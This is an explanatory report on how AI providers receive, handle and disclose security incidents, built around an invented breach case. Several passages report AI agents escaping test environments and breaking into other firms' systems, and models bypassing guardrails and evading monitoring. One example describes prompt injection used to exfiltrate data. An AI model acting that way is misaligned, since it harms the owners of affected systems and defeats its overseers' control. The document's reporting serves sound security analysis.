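# Security incident reporting for AI services: how breaches and denial-of-service attacks are reported, answered and disclosed

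## What is a security incident reporting protocol, and which events does it cover?

A security incident reporting protocol is the set of rules an organisation follows to receive reports of attacks on its systems, respond to them, and notify the people and authorities who need to know. An AI service is a model that a company offers to users or businesses over the internet, as an app or through a programming interface (API). The companies that run these services, here called providers, need a protocol because they hold other people's data, which intruders want. "Security incident reporting protocol" is also the name of an indicator in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a Stanford project that scores AI developers.

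An invented case shows who takes part. Plover, a provider, runs a popular chatbot. A travel agency, one of Plover's business customers, has built the chatbot's model into its booking site, where a user types in her passport number. Plover sends records of its chats to a supplier, a small analytics firm. At 2 a.m. on Saturday, an intruder logs in with a password stolen from the analytics firm and copies 40,000 transcripts. On Monday a freelance programmer, the finder, sees some of them for sale on a forum and writes to Plover's security address. Plover has to answer the finder, shut the intruder out, tell the travel agency and perhaps the user, and file a report with a regulator, in this case the data protection authority.

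### What counts as a security incident

Security specialists classify harm to a system as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality is lost when someone sees data they have no right to see, as at Plover. Integrity is lost when someone alters data or software without permission, for instance by planting false examples in a model's training data. Availability is lost when legitimate users cannot access the system.

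*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident guide of the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes events, adverse events and cybersecurity incidents. An event is anything observable that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is any event with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, including a power cut. A cybersecurity incident, as defined in a 2014 federal statute, is anything that "actually or imminently" endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information without legal authority. The guide's examples include a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) that floods a service with connection requests, and an attacker who puts customers' data at risk by obtaining administrator credentials at their software provider.

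The statute also counts violations of acceptable use policies as incidents, but a provider would be unwise to copy that part into a public promise. At most companies, such a violation means an employee installing forbidden software. At a chatbot provider, it would include every user request for something the terms prohibit. It is better to define a security incident more narrowly, as an event that has harmed the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data through an unauthorized act or access. Dropping the word "imminently" loses little, because the stolen administrator password in NIST's example is itself confidential data, so the narrower definition already covers its theft. An incident is also a data breach if someone has, without authorization, accessed, disclosed, altered or destroyed data or made it unavailable.

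### Four things that are something else

A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, whether or not anybody has. In October 2026 researchers at Cybernews found that 302.ai, a service that gives access to many AI models, had left a storage bucket open to the internet. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the bucket held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, and that there was no confirmed malicious access. On the evidence so far this is a vulnerability, although the Tech Times UK headline calls it a leak and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, calls it a breach. However, only complete access logs could show that no stranger opened the bucket, so a provider without them does better to treat the weakness as an incident.

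Services also go down when nobody is attacking them. Pingoru's *Fireworks incident* (2026), an entry on an outage-tracking site, records a "minor incident" on 28 April 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. The entry reports that one model's chat interface had recovered, but it opens and closes within the same minute and gives no cause. Engineers use "incident" for any interruption of this kind. A deliberate flood of traffic can look exactly the same from outside, and a status light doesn't show which of the two occurred. A security incident doesn't require malice, though. If a bug at Plover showed one user another user's chats, it would breach confidentiality just as a theft would.

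That leaves misuse by a user and faulty behaviour by the model. In the NIST workshop slides *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose sorting AI incidents by whether the AI is the object or the subject. It is the object when somebody compromises its security, for example by stealing the model or hiding instructions in text the model will read (prompt injection). It is the subject when the harm comes from its use or failure. Someone who gets a chatbot's help in making a bioweapon is misusing it, and a chatbot that invents a court ruling is malfunctioning, but neither case involves a break-in at Plover.

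The distinction between attacks and misuse is sometimes odd. Raunak and Cihon class model theft as an attack, but they class training an uncensored model by distillation, that is, on another model's answers, as misuse. Presumably the difference is that the person who copies a model this way has access to it as an account holder.

The same event can also be a malfunction at one company and a security incident at another. In July 2026 an intruder got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system running on a model that the company could not identify. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. They had broken out of a test environment, and Fortune (2026) confirmed that they had also reached the cloud platform Modal Labs, through a security gap in code that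 one of Modal's customers was running there. For OpenAI the event was a model malfunction, but Hugging Face had to replace stolen credentials and possibly warn customers, just as it would have after a break-in by a person. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, says that AI can be a target, a deceiver, or a force-multiplier for attackers or defenders. The AI is the victim only when it is the target, but the owner of a breached system has someone to notify in every case.

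Keeping security incidents in a separate category lets a provider make exact promises about them now, before there is agreement on what counts as an "AI incident". In a July 2025 guide that the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quotes to its clients, the security group OWASP wrote that "AI incident" had no widely accepted definition, while cybersecurity incidents were well understood.

### What intruders come for

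Hackers broke into Fireworks AI twice in October 2026 and stole most of the kinds of data an AI service holds. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, lists billing information, invoices, payment history, datasets and "secrets", meaning the credentials that people and programs use to log in. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) also lists incomplete models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a finished set can run the model without its maker.

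Chat transcripts were also stolen. Notion, which makes workspace software, had used Fireworks to classify its users' conversations with Notion's AI. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), most of the stolen transcripts of these conversations had no label showing who had written them or in which workspace. Notion still advised affected customers to treat the material as exposed and to replace any password or API key that someone had pasted into a chat. Transcripts are free text, so nobody knows what they contain without reading them, and uploaded files carry the same risk.

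*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports from the company's bulletin that Fireworks had no evidence that prompts or outputs had leaked from its inference service, which runs models on request. Both statements can be true. Notion had sent the transcripts to Fireworks for classification jobs, so Fireworks may have counted them as a dataset. A customer who read only the word "datasets" in a notice would probably not have guessed that it meant conversations.

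Thieves can profit from a stolen API key immediately, because it gives them access to a paid account that they can resell. Google's investigators call this trade LLMjacking. Greig quotes their figures of more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. A notice that arrives a week late is nearly useless against losses like these. SecurityWeek reports that after a breach at Braintrust, which stored its customers' keys to AI providers, one customer was confirmed as affected and three more reported suspicious jumps in their usage.

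In November 2025, an intruder broke into Mixpanel, an analytics supplier to OpenAI. OpenAI told its users that the intruder had not obtained chats, API requests, passwords, API keys, payment details or government IDs, which covers most of what customers worry about.

### The moments a protocol has to time

At Plover the week went as follows.

| Moment | What happened | Hours since the intrusion |
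|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Saturday, 02:00: the intruder copies the transcripts | 0 |
| Report | Monday, 09:00: the finder's email arrives | 55 |
| Detection | Monday, 15:00: an engineer reads the email and replies | 61 |
| Awareness | Wednesday, 10:00: server logs confirm the copying | 104 |
| Containment | Wednesday, 18:00: Plover cuts off the supplier's account | 112 |
| Notification | Friday, 12:00: Plover writes to the regulator and the travel agency | 154 |
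| Publication | The next Monday, 09:00: Plover posts an account on its website | 223 |

Detection happens when the first sign of trouble reaches a person or tool able to act on it. Awareness usually comes later, when the organisation is reasonably certain that a reportable incident has occurred, and legal and contractual deadlines tend to run from then. NIST's guide describes a related step, in which a team "declares" an incident once the facts meet criteria written beforehand. Containment stops an incident from spreading or continuing, though repair may take weeks more. A notification goes directly to a regulator, a customer or an affected person, whereas publication makes an account of the incident public. The engineer's reply on Monday afternoon is an acknowledgement, which only confirms receipt.

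Suppose that Plover's website says "We respond to security incidents within 72 hours." Plover met that limit if the response time is measured from the finder's email to the reply (6 hours), from the email to containment (57 hours), or from awareness to notification (50 hours). It missed the limit if the time is measured from the email to notification (99 hours) or from the intrusion to containment (112 hours). Because the promise doesn't say which events start and end the 72 hours, Plover's lawyer and the travel agency's lawyer could disagree about whether Plover kept it and both be right.

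Not every starting point for the 72-hour deadline is usable. If the clock had started at the intrusion, Plover would have had 17 hours left, since it heard nothing until hour 55. If an intruder stayed hidden for a month, the deadline would be impossible to meet. If the clock starts when the provider becomes aware of the intrusion, the provider controls when it starts. Had the engineers put off checking the logs until Friday, the 72 hours would have begun on Friday. A deadline that runs from awareness therefore also needs a limit on how long the provider may take to investigate a credible report. The arrival of an email has neither problem, because both sides can see the timestamp.

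These moments do not always occur in this order, and some occur more than once. Hugging Face published its account in the same week that it detected the intrusion, before notifying those affected. It was still working out whether the intruder had touched customer data, and it promised to contact anyone affected directly. At Fireworks, the second intruder reached the company's development machines on 24 October and was detected that day, according to 杨's summary. Notion heard on 2 November that thieves had accessed a small set of data, which proved to be synthetic test material. It heard on 6 November that they might have accessed customer data, and learned on 8 November which dataset was involved. Fireworks updated its public bulletin on 9 November, 16 days after the intrusion. A record with only one notification date for Notion would leave out most of this sequence.

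### Reporting, response and sharing

In a company's security policy, "reporting" often means that an outsider writes to the company, while in a statute it generally means that the company writes to an authority. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, uses the second sense in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief of 12 May. The brief separates reporting from two activities that people often confuse with it.

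| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a defined window | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Back and forth among all participants | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

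Plover is sharing information when it warns other AI companies about the intruder's methods, reporting when it files with the data protection authority, and responding when it cuts off the supplier's account.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that mixing these up produces bad rules. If telling a competitor about a near miss triggered a legal duty to report, companies would stop telling each other about near misses. And if a deadline assumes that the company has already found the root cause, the authority will get premature and unreliable reports. The Forum represents companies that would have to file these reports and would benefit from precise definitions and longer timelines. Still, its point about root causes holds in Plover's case, because at hour 61 the company's engineer knew that transcripts were for sale but had no idea how they had got out. Early reports should therefore not have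 to explain the cause, but that doesn't justify delaying them.

A provider's policy governs some of these activities more than others. The provider alone decides how to respond. The law sets when a report to authorities is required and its deadline, so the policy can add little beyond who files it. Sharing is mostly voluntary, and the Forum's member firms signed an agreement on it in March 2025. The three-way scheme also leaves out incident reports from outsiders and public statements by the company, both of which matter a good deal to people outside it. Nelson and colleagues include both. They recommend that organisations give third parties a way to report possible incidents and take those reports seriously, and they treat notifying affected customers and speaking to the public as separate jobs.

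They also list what most incident response policies contain: scope, definitions, performance measures, and who has the authority to shut systems down. Those are instructions to staff. The finder, the travel agency and the user will read Plover's published protocol to learn how to submit a report, how fast the company will respond, when that response time starts and ends, and what the company will make public or keep private.

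## How do outsiders report an incident to an AI company, and what answer are they promised?

The programmer who saw Plover's transcripts for sale had an address to write to and got a reply in six hours. People who report incidents to real AI companies can't count on either. The companies write their terms mainly for security researchers who have found a vulnerability, rather than for people who have come across a breach. At OpenAI, a researcher who reports a weakness can expect a reply within a few days, confidentiality, a say in when the details come out, and perhaps money. If the report is of an actual break-in, OpenAI instead tells the sender to encrypt the message and demands that they attach no conditions to it.

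### Finding the contact

In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. The researchers didn't know whom to tell. According to Wired, they wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find or guess. Somebody closed the database within about half an hour, but the researchers had received no reply when Wired published its story.

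The quick fix was partly luck, since a guessed address may not exist, or may belong to somebody who deletes the message as spam. The message may also reach the wrong person, who then learns where to find an open database. The standard way for websites to avoid this is a text file called security.txt, which sits at a fixed location on the site and gives the address for security reports.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the existing reporting channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and some people who find flaws give up and post them on social media.

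Four of the 12 systems belong to AI developers. The table also includes the forms of CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which both handle security reports about anyone's systems. HackerOne and Bugcrowd are platforms that receive reports on a company's behalf.

| Form | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Total fields |
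|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google (AI vulnerability programme) | Vulnerabilities | No | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | No | 4 | 7 |
| OpenAI (Report Content) | Safety incidents | No | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | Security incidents | No | 18–20 | 28–45 |

A report from Plover's finder would not fit any of the four developers' forms. The finder can describe the result of a vulnerability but not the vulnerability itself, and stolen transcripts are not a case of a model producing harmful content. Of the 12 systems, only CISA's is specifically for security incidents. Several public databases accept AI incidents of every kind, but the people who run them can't remove an intruder from Plover's servers. A company may take incident reports somewhere other than its vulnerability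 form, as OpenAI does.

Some useful tips don't concern software bugs. In April 2026, an outsider's tip led Anthropic to confirm a problem involving a few contractors at its data-labeling vendors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. People with tips like that need a contact address where they aren't first asked for the steps to reproduce a bug.

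### Writing the report

A report about stolen data usually contains some of the data or a link to where it is for sale. Sending the report by ordinary email creates another copy that someone could steal. Public-key encryption solves this. The company publishes a key that anyone can use to lock a message, and only the company has the matching key that unlocks it.

In two sentences of instructions, OpenAI tells anyone reporting an incident to submit an encrypted report "immediately" and to share unconditionally. Security researchers will have no trouble with the encryption, but a clerk at a travel agency who notices strange bookings may never have encrypted anything. If the method involves more than filling in a secure web form, the clerk may well delay the report. A provider can avoid that by also accepting an unencrypted first message with no sensitive details.

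Finders, the people who write reports, told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to sort the reports quickly. AI developers said they needed to know the model, its version, how the finder had accessed it (through a website, an API or someone else's product) and the finder's location, because laws differ by place. Most forms ask only for the model's name and leave the rest to a free-text box.

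Those details help an engineer reproduce a flaw in a model, but most of them are irrelevant to a break-in. Plover would want the address of the forum post, the time the finder saw it, a few lines of transcript to compare with its logs, and a way to reply. A finder's report, like an early report to an authority, should not have to explain how the intruder got in.

Whether the finder has already told the public, or plans to, matters for both kinds of report. Recipients described this information as critical for deciding what to handle first, but only CERT/CC and Google ask for it. For Plover, it would determine whether the travel agency hears about the theft from Plover or from a journalist.

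Sending some material can be dangerous, because transcripts and uploaded files can include child sexual abuse material, real or generated, and possessing it is a crime in many places regardless of motive. Of the 12 systems compared in the survey, only the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, has guidance on this in its form, though Google directs researchers to a separate channel for illegal content. Providers should tell finders to describe such material and not to copy it.

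### What OpenAI promises in return

OpenAI (2025) set out its commitments on vulnerabilities in its *CVE assignment policy* of 20 November 2025. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each listed vulnerability a number. The table compares that policy with OpenAI's two sentences on incidents. "Silent" means that the text does not address the point.

| | Report of a vulnerability | Report of a security incident |
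|---|---|---|
| First reply | "We will aim to acknowledge receipt" within 3 business days | Silent |
| Triage | OpenAI will validate the report and determine impact and severity | Silent |
| Updates | "when there is noteworthy information to share, as appropriate" | Silent |
| Time to fix | Silent | Silent |
| Confidentiality | OpenAI keeps the report to itself and "relevant partners" | The finder must share "unconditionally" |
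| Publication | OpenAI and the finder coordinate a timeline once a fix or sufficient mitigation is in place | Silent |
| Credit | By name or alias, if the finder asks | Silent |
| Payment | Possible, if the report came through the bug bounty | Silent |

If a finder writes at six o'clock on a Friday evening, a reply within three business days could come as late as Wednesday, five days later. That is acceptable for a weakness that nobody has exploited, but far too slow for a stolen API key, which can cost its owner a large sum in a day. OpenAI also describes its response time as an aim, not a commitment. Even a prompt reply doesn't end an intruder's access. Plover's intruder still had access for two days after the engineer wrote back.

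Someone who has reported an incident to OpenAI and is deciding whether to wait for a reply or call a journalist has only the company's published terms to go on. Staff may answer faster than those terms promise, perhaps within minutes, because they have good reason to hurry.

OpenAI's promise of updates is weak because the company decides what is noteworthy. A finder who hears nothing for a month can't tell whether the engineers are still working or have forgotten the report. OpenAI could resolve that doubt with very little effort by sending a message every two weeks, even when there is no news.

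There is a more serious gap at the end of the process. OpenAI asks finders not to share the details while it works on a fix, and it will discuss a publication date only once a fix or an adequate stopgap is in place. It sets no deadline for the fix. A finder who goes along with this has therefore agreed to keep quiet for an unlimited time. OpenAI could reply that some repairs really do take months and that a date set in advance might expose users to a hole that is still open. That's a good argument for allowing extensions, but not for leaving out the date altogether. (OpenAI does word it as a request, so an impatient finder can refuse.)

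The rules on CVE numbers also limit what the public finds out. OpenAI generally assigns a number to a vulnerability in software it distributes, such as a desktop app, but generally not to one on its own servers, and it rules out numbers for misconfigurations. Under these rules, a database left open like DeepSeek's would not get a number. This makes some sense, since users can update an app but can't fix somebody else's server. However, an AI service runs mostly on the provider's servers, so many of the weaknesses that could expose customers' chats will never appear in the CVE catalogue, and the public will hear of them only if the company or the finder publishes an account.

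OpenAI may, at its discretion, pay for a report that arrives through its bug bounty, but its policy offers no payment for a report that arrives any other way. It is probably right to promise no payment for incident reports, because a thief could pose as the finder of the data they stole, and paying for its return would amount to a ransom. Public credit would tempt thieves less, and OpenAI could offer it for both kinds of report.

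### The condition on incident reports

OpenAI does not explain what "unconditionally" means. The plainest reading is that the finder may not attach any terms, such as withholding some of the evidence until OpenAI pays, setting a deadline for publication, or demanding that the police be kept out of it. One good reason for this condition is that a company may have to pass the details to a regulator, a supplier or another victim within hours, and it can't do that freely if the finder has reserved a right to object. The condition also helps the company tell finders apart from extortionists.

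But the same word also rules out reasonable conditions. Suppose the travel agency notices strange activity on its account with Plover. Its logs would help Plover's engineers, but they contain passengers' names, and the agency may have promised passengers to use their data only for bookings. Or suppose an employee of the analytics firm knows how the password leaked and is afraid of being fired. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the agency and the employee would each have to share their information without any restriction or find another way to pass it on.

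Oddly, OpenAI accepts a restriction on vulnerability reports, where less is at stake. It promises to keep them confidential, except that it may share them with relevant partners. A narrower clause for incidents could say that the provider may give the information to authorities and affected companies, will not negotiate over payment, and will not name the finder without consent. That would serve the legitimate purposes of the condition without deterring the employee.

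### Jailbreaks and the edge of the scope

OpenAI's vulnerability policy excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, as well as invented facts and other faults in what the model writes. It directs reports of these problems to "dedicated channels". The exclusion mostly makes sense, since a jailbreak is usually misuse rather than a break-in, and the engineers who would deal with a stolen password don't retrain models. If every successful jailbreak went to the security team, the volume could delay its response to real intrusions.

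Manipulating a model can also be a way of stealing data. For example, if someone hides text in a hotel's web page, the chatbot on a travel agency's site might read it and send a customer's passport number to a stranger. The attacker has used a prompt to change the model's behaviour, which looks like one of OpenAI's exclusions, but the attack has also exposed confidential data, which OpenAI's policy covers. Someone who finds the flaw could read the policy either way. Google makes finer distinctions, with four categories of prompt attack, three of which are in scope for its vulnerability programme, and a separate channel for content violations.

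It would be simpler to sort reports by effect. If data went to someone with no right to it, the security team should get the report, whatever method the attacker used. The provider can also accept a report at any of its addresses and forward it internally, because its staff know the difference between the categories and the finder often doesn't.

Anthropic has moved towards accepting reports of at least one kind of jailbreak. Quartz (2026) reported that the company would open a HackerOne programme for possible "cyber jailbreaks" of its model Fable 5. Anthropic was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale covers how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover. These plans don't make a jailbreak a security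 incident, but they do suggest that a company can handle jailbreak reports through the same kind of platform as software bugs, and that OpenAI excludes them because of workload rather than technical necessity.

### The finder's legal risk

People who find flaws also have to worry about being sued. Terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which a company's lawyers could interpret as covering ordinary security research. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel ask companies to offer a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the company's rules for testing.

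A promise in that form protects people who test systems. OpenAI's help page on vulnerabilities, for example, directs readers to a policy that explains how to request authorization and which tests are in scope. Plover's finder tested nothing, so they had nothing to request authorization for. They came across stolen data and may have downloaded a sample to check that it was real, which a cautious lawyer could describe as handling stolen goods. A safe harbor for incidents would have to mention such people explicitly and limit them to viewing only what they need to recognise the problem.

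Finders who don't trust the promise may prefer to report anonymously. Only three of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey allow this, and of those, only Anthropic's belongs to an AI developer. But a company can't question a finder it can't reach. Longpre and Appel therefore recommend a reporting interface where an anonymous finder can stay in touch while the company reproduces and fixes the problem. Many companies offer only an email address, which doesn't allow this kind of anonymous contact.

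### What the Transparency Index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Seven of these concern monitoring after a model's release. They include a bug bounty, a policy for outsiders disclosing flaws, a safe harbor, and the "security incident reporting protocol".

The name of that last indicator suggests a procedure, but its one-line definition is about disclosure: "Are major security incidents involving the model disclosed?" A company could have a good procedure for receiving outsiders' reports without disclosing its break-ins, or the reverse. As an example of the existing practice behind the indicators, the team cites Amazon's security bulletins, which the company uses to make announcements, not to receive reports. The definition is only a summary, however, and the team keeps longer notes on what earns each point.

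The published scores for the group of seven are as follows.

| Company | Points out of 7 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 7 |
| Writer | 6 |
| AI21 Labs, OpenAI | 5 |
| Amazon, Anthropic | 4 |
| Google, Mistral | 3 |
| Meta | 2 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI | 0 |

IBM must have met the incident indicator, because it met all seven, and the four companies at the bottom must have missed it. OpenAI and Anthropic must either both have met it or both have missed it. The team reports that Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI did, with two exceptions, and only one of those, the bug bounty, is in this group. Without that point, OpenAI has four, which must be the same four that Anthropic has. The totals don't show whether the other six companies met the indicator.

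The team gathered its evidence in May and June 2025, several months after Wiz's researchers had to guess at email addresses. DeepSeek still got no point for a clearly defined process for outsiders to disclose flaws, even though a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searching.

Seven companies, including IBM and OpenAI, wrote their own reports for the Index. For the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the team collected public documents with help from an AI agent. Two team members scored each indicator separately, agreeing on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and discussing the other 138. Each company then saw its draft scores and could respond. Companies clarified or updated an average of 18.9 disclosures each, and the average score rose by nearly ten points.

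This index carefully measures what companies disclose, but a point doesn't show that a protocol works. The scorers read documents and did not send each company a test report to time its reply. A company can even earn some points by admitting that it does nothing. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, one of the 13 scored reports, the note on safety measures added after a model's initial training says that a developer gets the point if it "reports that it does not mitigate risk in this way". That rule is sensible for measuring transparency, but it is a good reason not to treat the scores as a measure of security.

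Scores also depend on effort. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't, and almost every disclosure by IBM, the top scorer, follows the format of the examples that the team supplied. The team suggests that these companies revealed information that outsiders could not have found, and that companies unwilling to write a report may be less open in general. Both explanations are plausible. Even a disclosure written to win a point has some value, because customers can quote it back to the company later. But IBM's score of seven out of seven doesn't measure how long it takes to reply to someone who reports an incident.

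The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, includes an indicator on incident reporting in its index of AI companies. It recorded "No information found" on "serious incident reporting frameworks" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute was looking mainly at reports to governments and the public, so the finding is little evidence of whether a company reads its security inbox.

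The companies may still have plans. OpenAI told the institute in a survey that it had formal incident response plans, with thresholds for escalation and staff on call. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and at least one full emergency drill in the past year. These are the companies' own answers, and they concern AI safety emergencies more than break-ins. The institute also listed national rules that require DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to report to the authorities, but those rules are about unlawful content. Someone who found a stolen transcript could not learn from these answers or rules where to send it.

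### One report for several companies

Many flaws affect AI models from several companies, because a trick that works on one model often works on others. *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors that Longpre and Appel summarise, proposes a common system for reporting such flaws. Finders would fill in a standard report with the system affected, the time, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policies it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, they would add how often the bad answer appeared. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to everyone who had to act, such as developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The public would see it after a delay.

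FLARE-AI, which several of the same people released in the summer of 2026, provides the form and the routing but not the centre. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the finder gets directions to the proper authorities and the form ends there. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. Finders must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

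The software then produces a machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the systems the finder has named. The finder chooses who gets it, or downloads the file and sends it personally. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy. This could save considerable time. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

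Much of this is still planned. When Zhu and colleagues announced the tool on 1 July 2026, it was a working demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One route sends reports to VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. Experts there will review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the companies affected, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This review is valuable because a company is more likely to act on a report that CERT/CC has already checked. The designers had security researchers try early versions on real flaws, then fixed the parts that were confusing. They have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

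Longpre and colleagues raise some of the following objections themselves. A service that collects descriptions of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. If it didn't store the reports, attackers could still steal copies from recipients' inboxes, and a single careless recipient could expose a report sent to ten organisations. Large companies will also find it easier than small ones to connect their systems to the machine-readable format.

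Sending a report to many recipients also conflicts with the terms that companies set for finders. OpenAI asks finders not to share the details of a vulnerability until it has a fix. A finder who uses FLARE-AI to tell OpenAI, two of its competitors and a public database before then goes against that request, even if each recipient needed to know. FLARE-AI's designers consulted OpenAI staff, among other experts, so the company may not mind. It would still help if OpenAI's policy explicitly let finders share details with other affected developers and recognised coordinators before a fix is ready.

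*Position: Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on the disclosure of weaknesses in AI, objects more broadly that applying existing reporting methods to AI security, whether from cybersecurity or from other AI reporting, is "doomed to fail". One difficulty it lists is protecting the intellectual property in data and models. This concern has some force for flaws inside a model, because a company may be unable to show that it has fixed the problem without revealing how the model works. It has much less force for stolen passwords and open databases, which are ordinary security failures that existing reporting methods suit well.

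FLARE-AI's form is less useful for incidents because it is built around a flaw and treats an incident as something the flaw has caused. The person who found Plover's transcripts for sale has seen only the consequences. There is also little reason to tell Plover's competitors about the sale on Monday morning, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely while the intruder still has access.

The routing would have helped if the theft had happened at a supplier that several providers shared. If the forum post had offered transcripts from Plover and two of its rivals, all copied from the same analytics firm, the finder would have had to look up three contacts, complete three forms and accept three sets of conditions without the routing. With it, a single submission could have reached all three companies that morning, if each had agreed to receive reports that way.

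## What happens between the first alert and the end of an incident?

The response begins once an email reporting the incident reaches the right inbox. In April 2025 Nelson and colleagues replaced a NIST guide from 2012, when most incidents were narrow in scope and a team could finish with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they advise teams to share lessons as they learn them instead of waiting until the end. They group the work into detecting, responding and recovering. It can be divided further into seven stages, each of which produces facts that the provider will need when it writes to a customer or a regulator.

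| Stage | What the team does | What a later notice needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notices a first sign of trouble | When the sign came and who spotted it |
| Triage | Checks whether an incident has really occurred | When the provider became reasonably certain |
| Severity rating | Estimates the harm and how fast it is growing | Who is affected and how urgently they must act |
| Containment | Stops the incident from spreading | Whether the intruder still has access |
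| Removal | Closes the way in and replaces stolen credentials | How the intruder got in, and which keys customers must replace |
| Recovery | Restores systems and checks them | Whether the service is safe to use again |
| Review | Works out the causes and what to change | The corrected timeline, the cause and the fixes |

The stages overlap, and a team may return to one several times. Someone also has to record the facts as they emerge, because a notice written from memory days later is likely to contain mistakes.

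Nelson and colleagues wrote for all kinds of organisations. Raunak and Cihon announced in May 2026 that NIST planned to update its advice for attacks on AI systems, but for now most AI-specific advice comes from industry.

### Noticing the intruder

An intruder with a stolen password looks much like the account's owner, so the first clue is often a change in how the account is used. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists what an AI system should record about each request, including the time, the account, the prompt, the answer, the model version, the amount of text processed and any outside tools the model used. A jump in the amount of text may mean that someone is running up charges on a stolen API key.

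Many companies don't have these records when they need them. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) describes what the incident team at Amazon Web Services (AWS) finds when customers call for help, and writes that prompt logs and model histories don't exist unless they were collected before the incident.

It is harder to decide how long to keep the logs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives the example of a company that discovers an attacker has been using prompt injection against its AI assistant for three weeks. Saul recommends keeping logs for at least the average time it takes to detect an incident, starting with the most important systems. An average is a weak standard because the early logs could already be gone when a company discovers an incident that stayed hidden for longer than that.

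Triage starts with a quick check of whether the report is true. Plover's engineer can search the company's records for the lines of transcript the finder saw. If the lines are there, somebody outside has Plover's data. If they aren't, the seller may have made them up or stolen them from another company.

### What tens of thousands of incidents do to triage

On 26 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Mills's unnamed sources were counting episodes in which the companies' own models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though the headline called them "security incidents". The models had bypassed guardrails, escaped from test environments, hijacked websites or tried to get around monitoring. The total included both failed and successful attempts,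 in internal tests and in the real world. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave.

A few episodes of this kind are also security incidents in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website, and they leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Mills doesn't say how many of the tens of thousands of episodes affected anyone else's systems or data, and reports that most were not known to have caused real-world harm. The total is therefore not a count of break-ins or evidence of how often outsiders break into OpenAI or Anthropic.

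The number is so high partly because the companies run many tests. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of one experiment, where escaping was the only way to complete the task. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts, and Mills's sources say the big companies do hundreds of thousands of runs or more.

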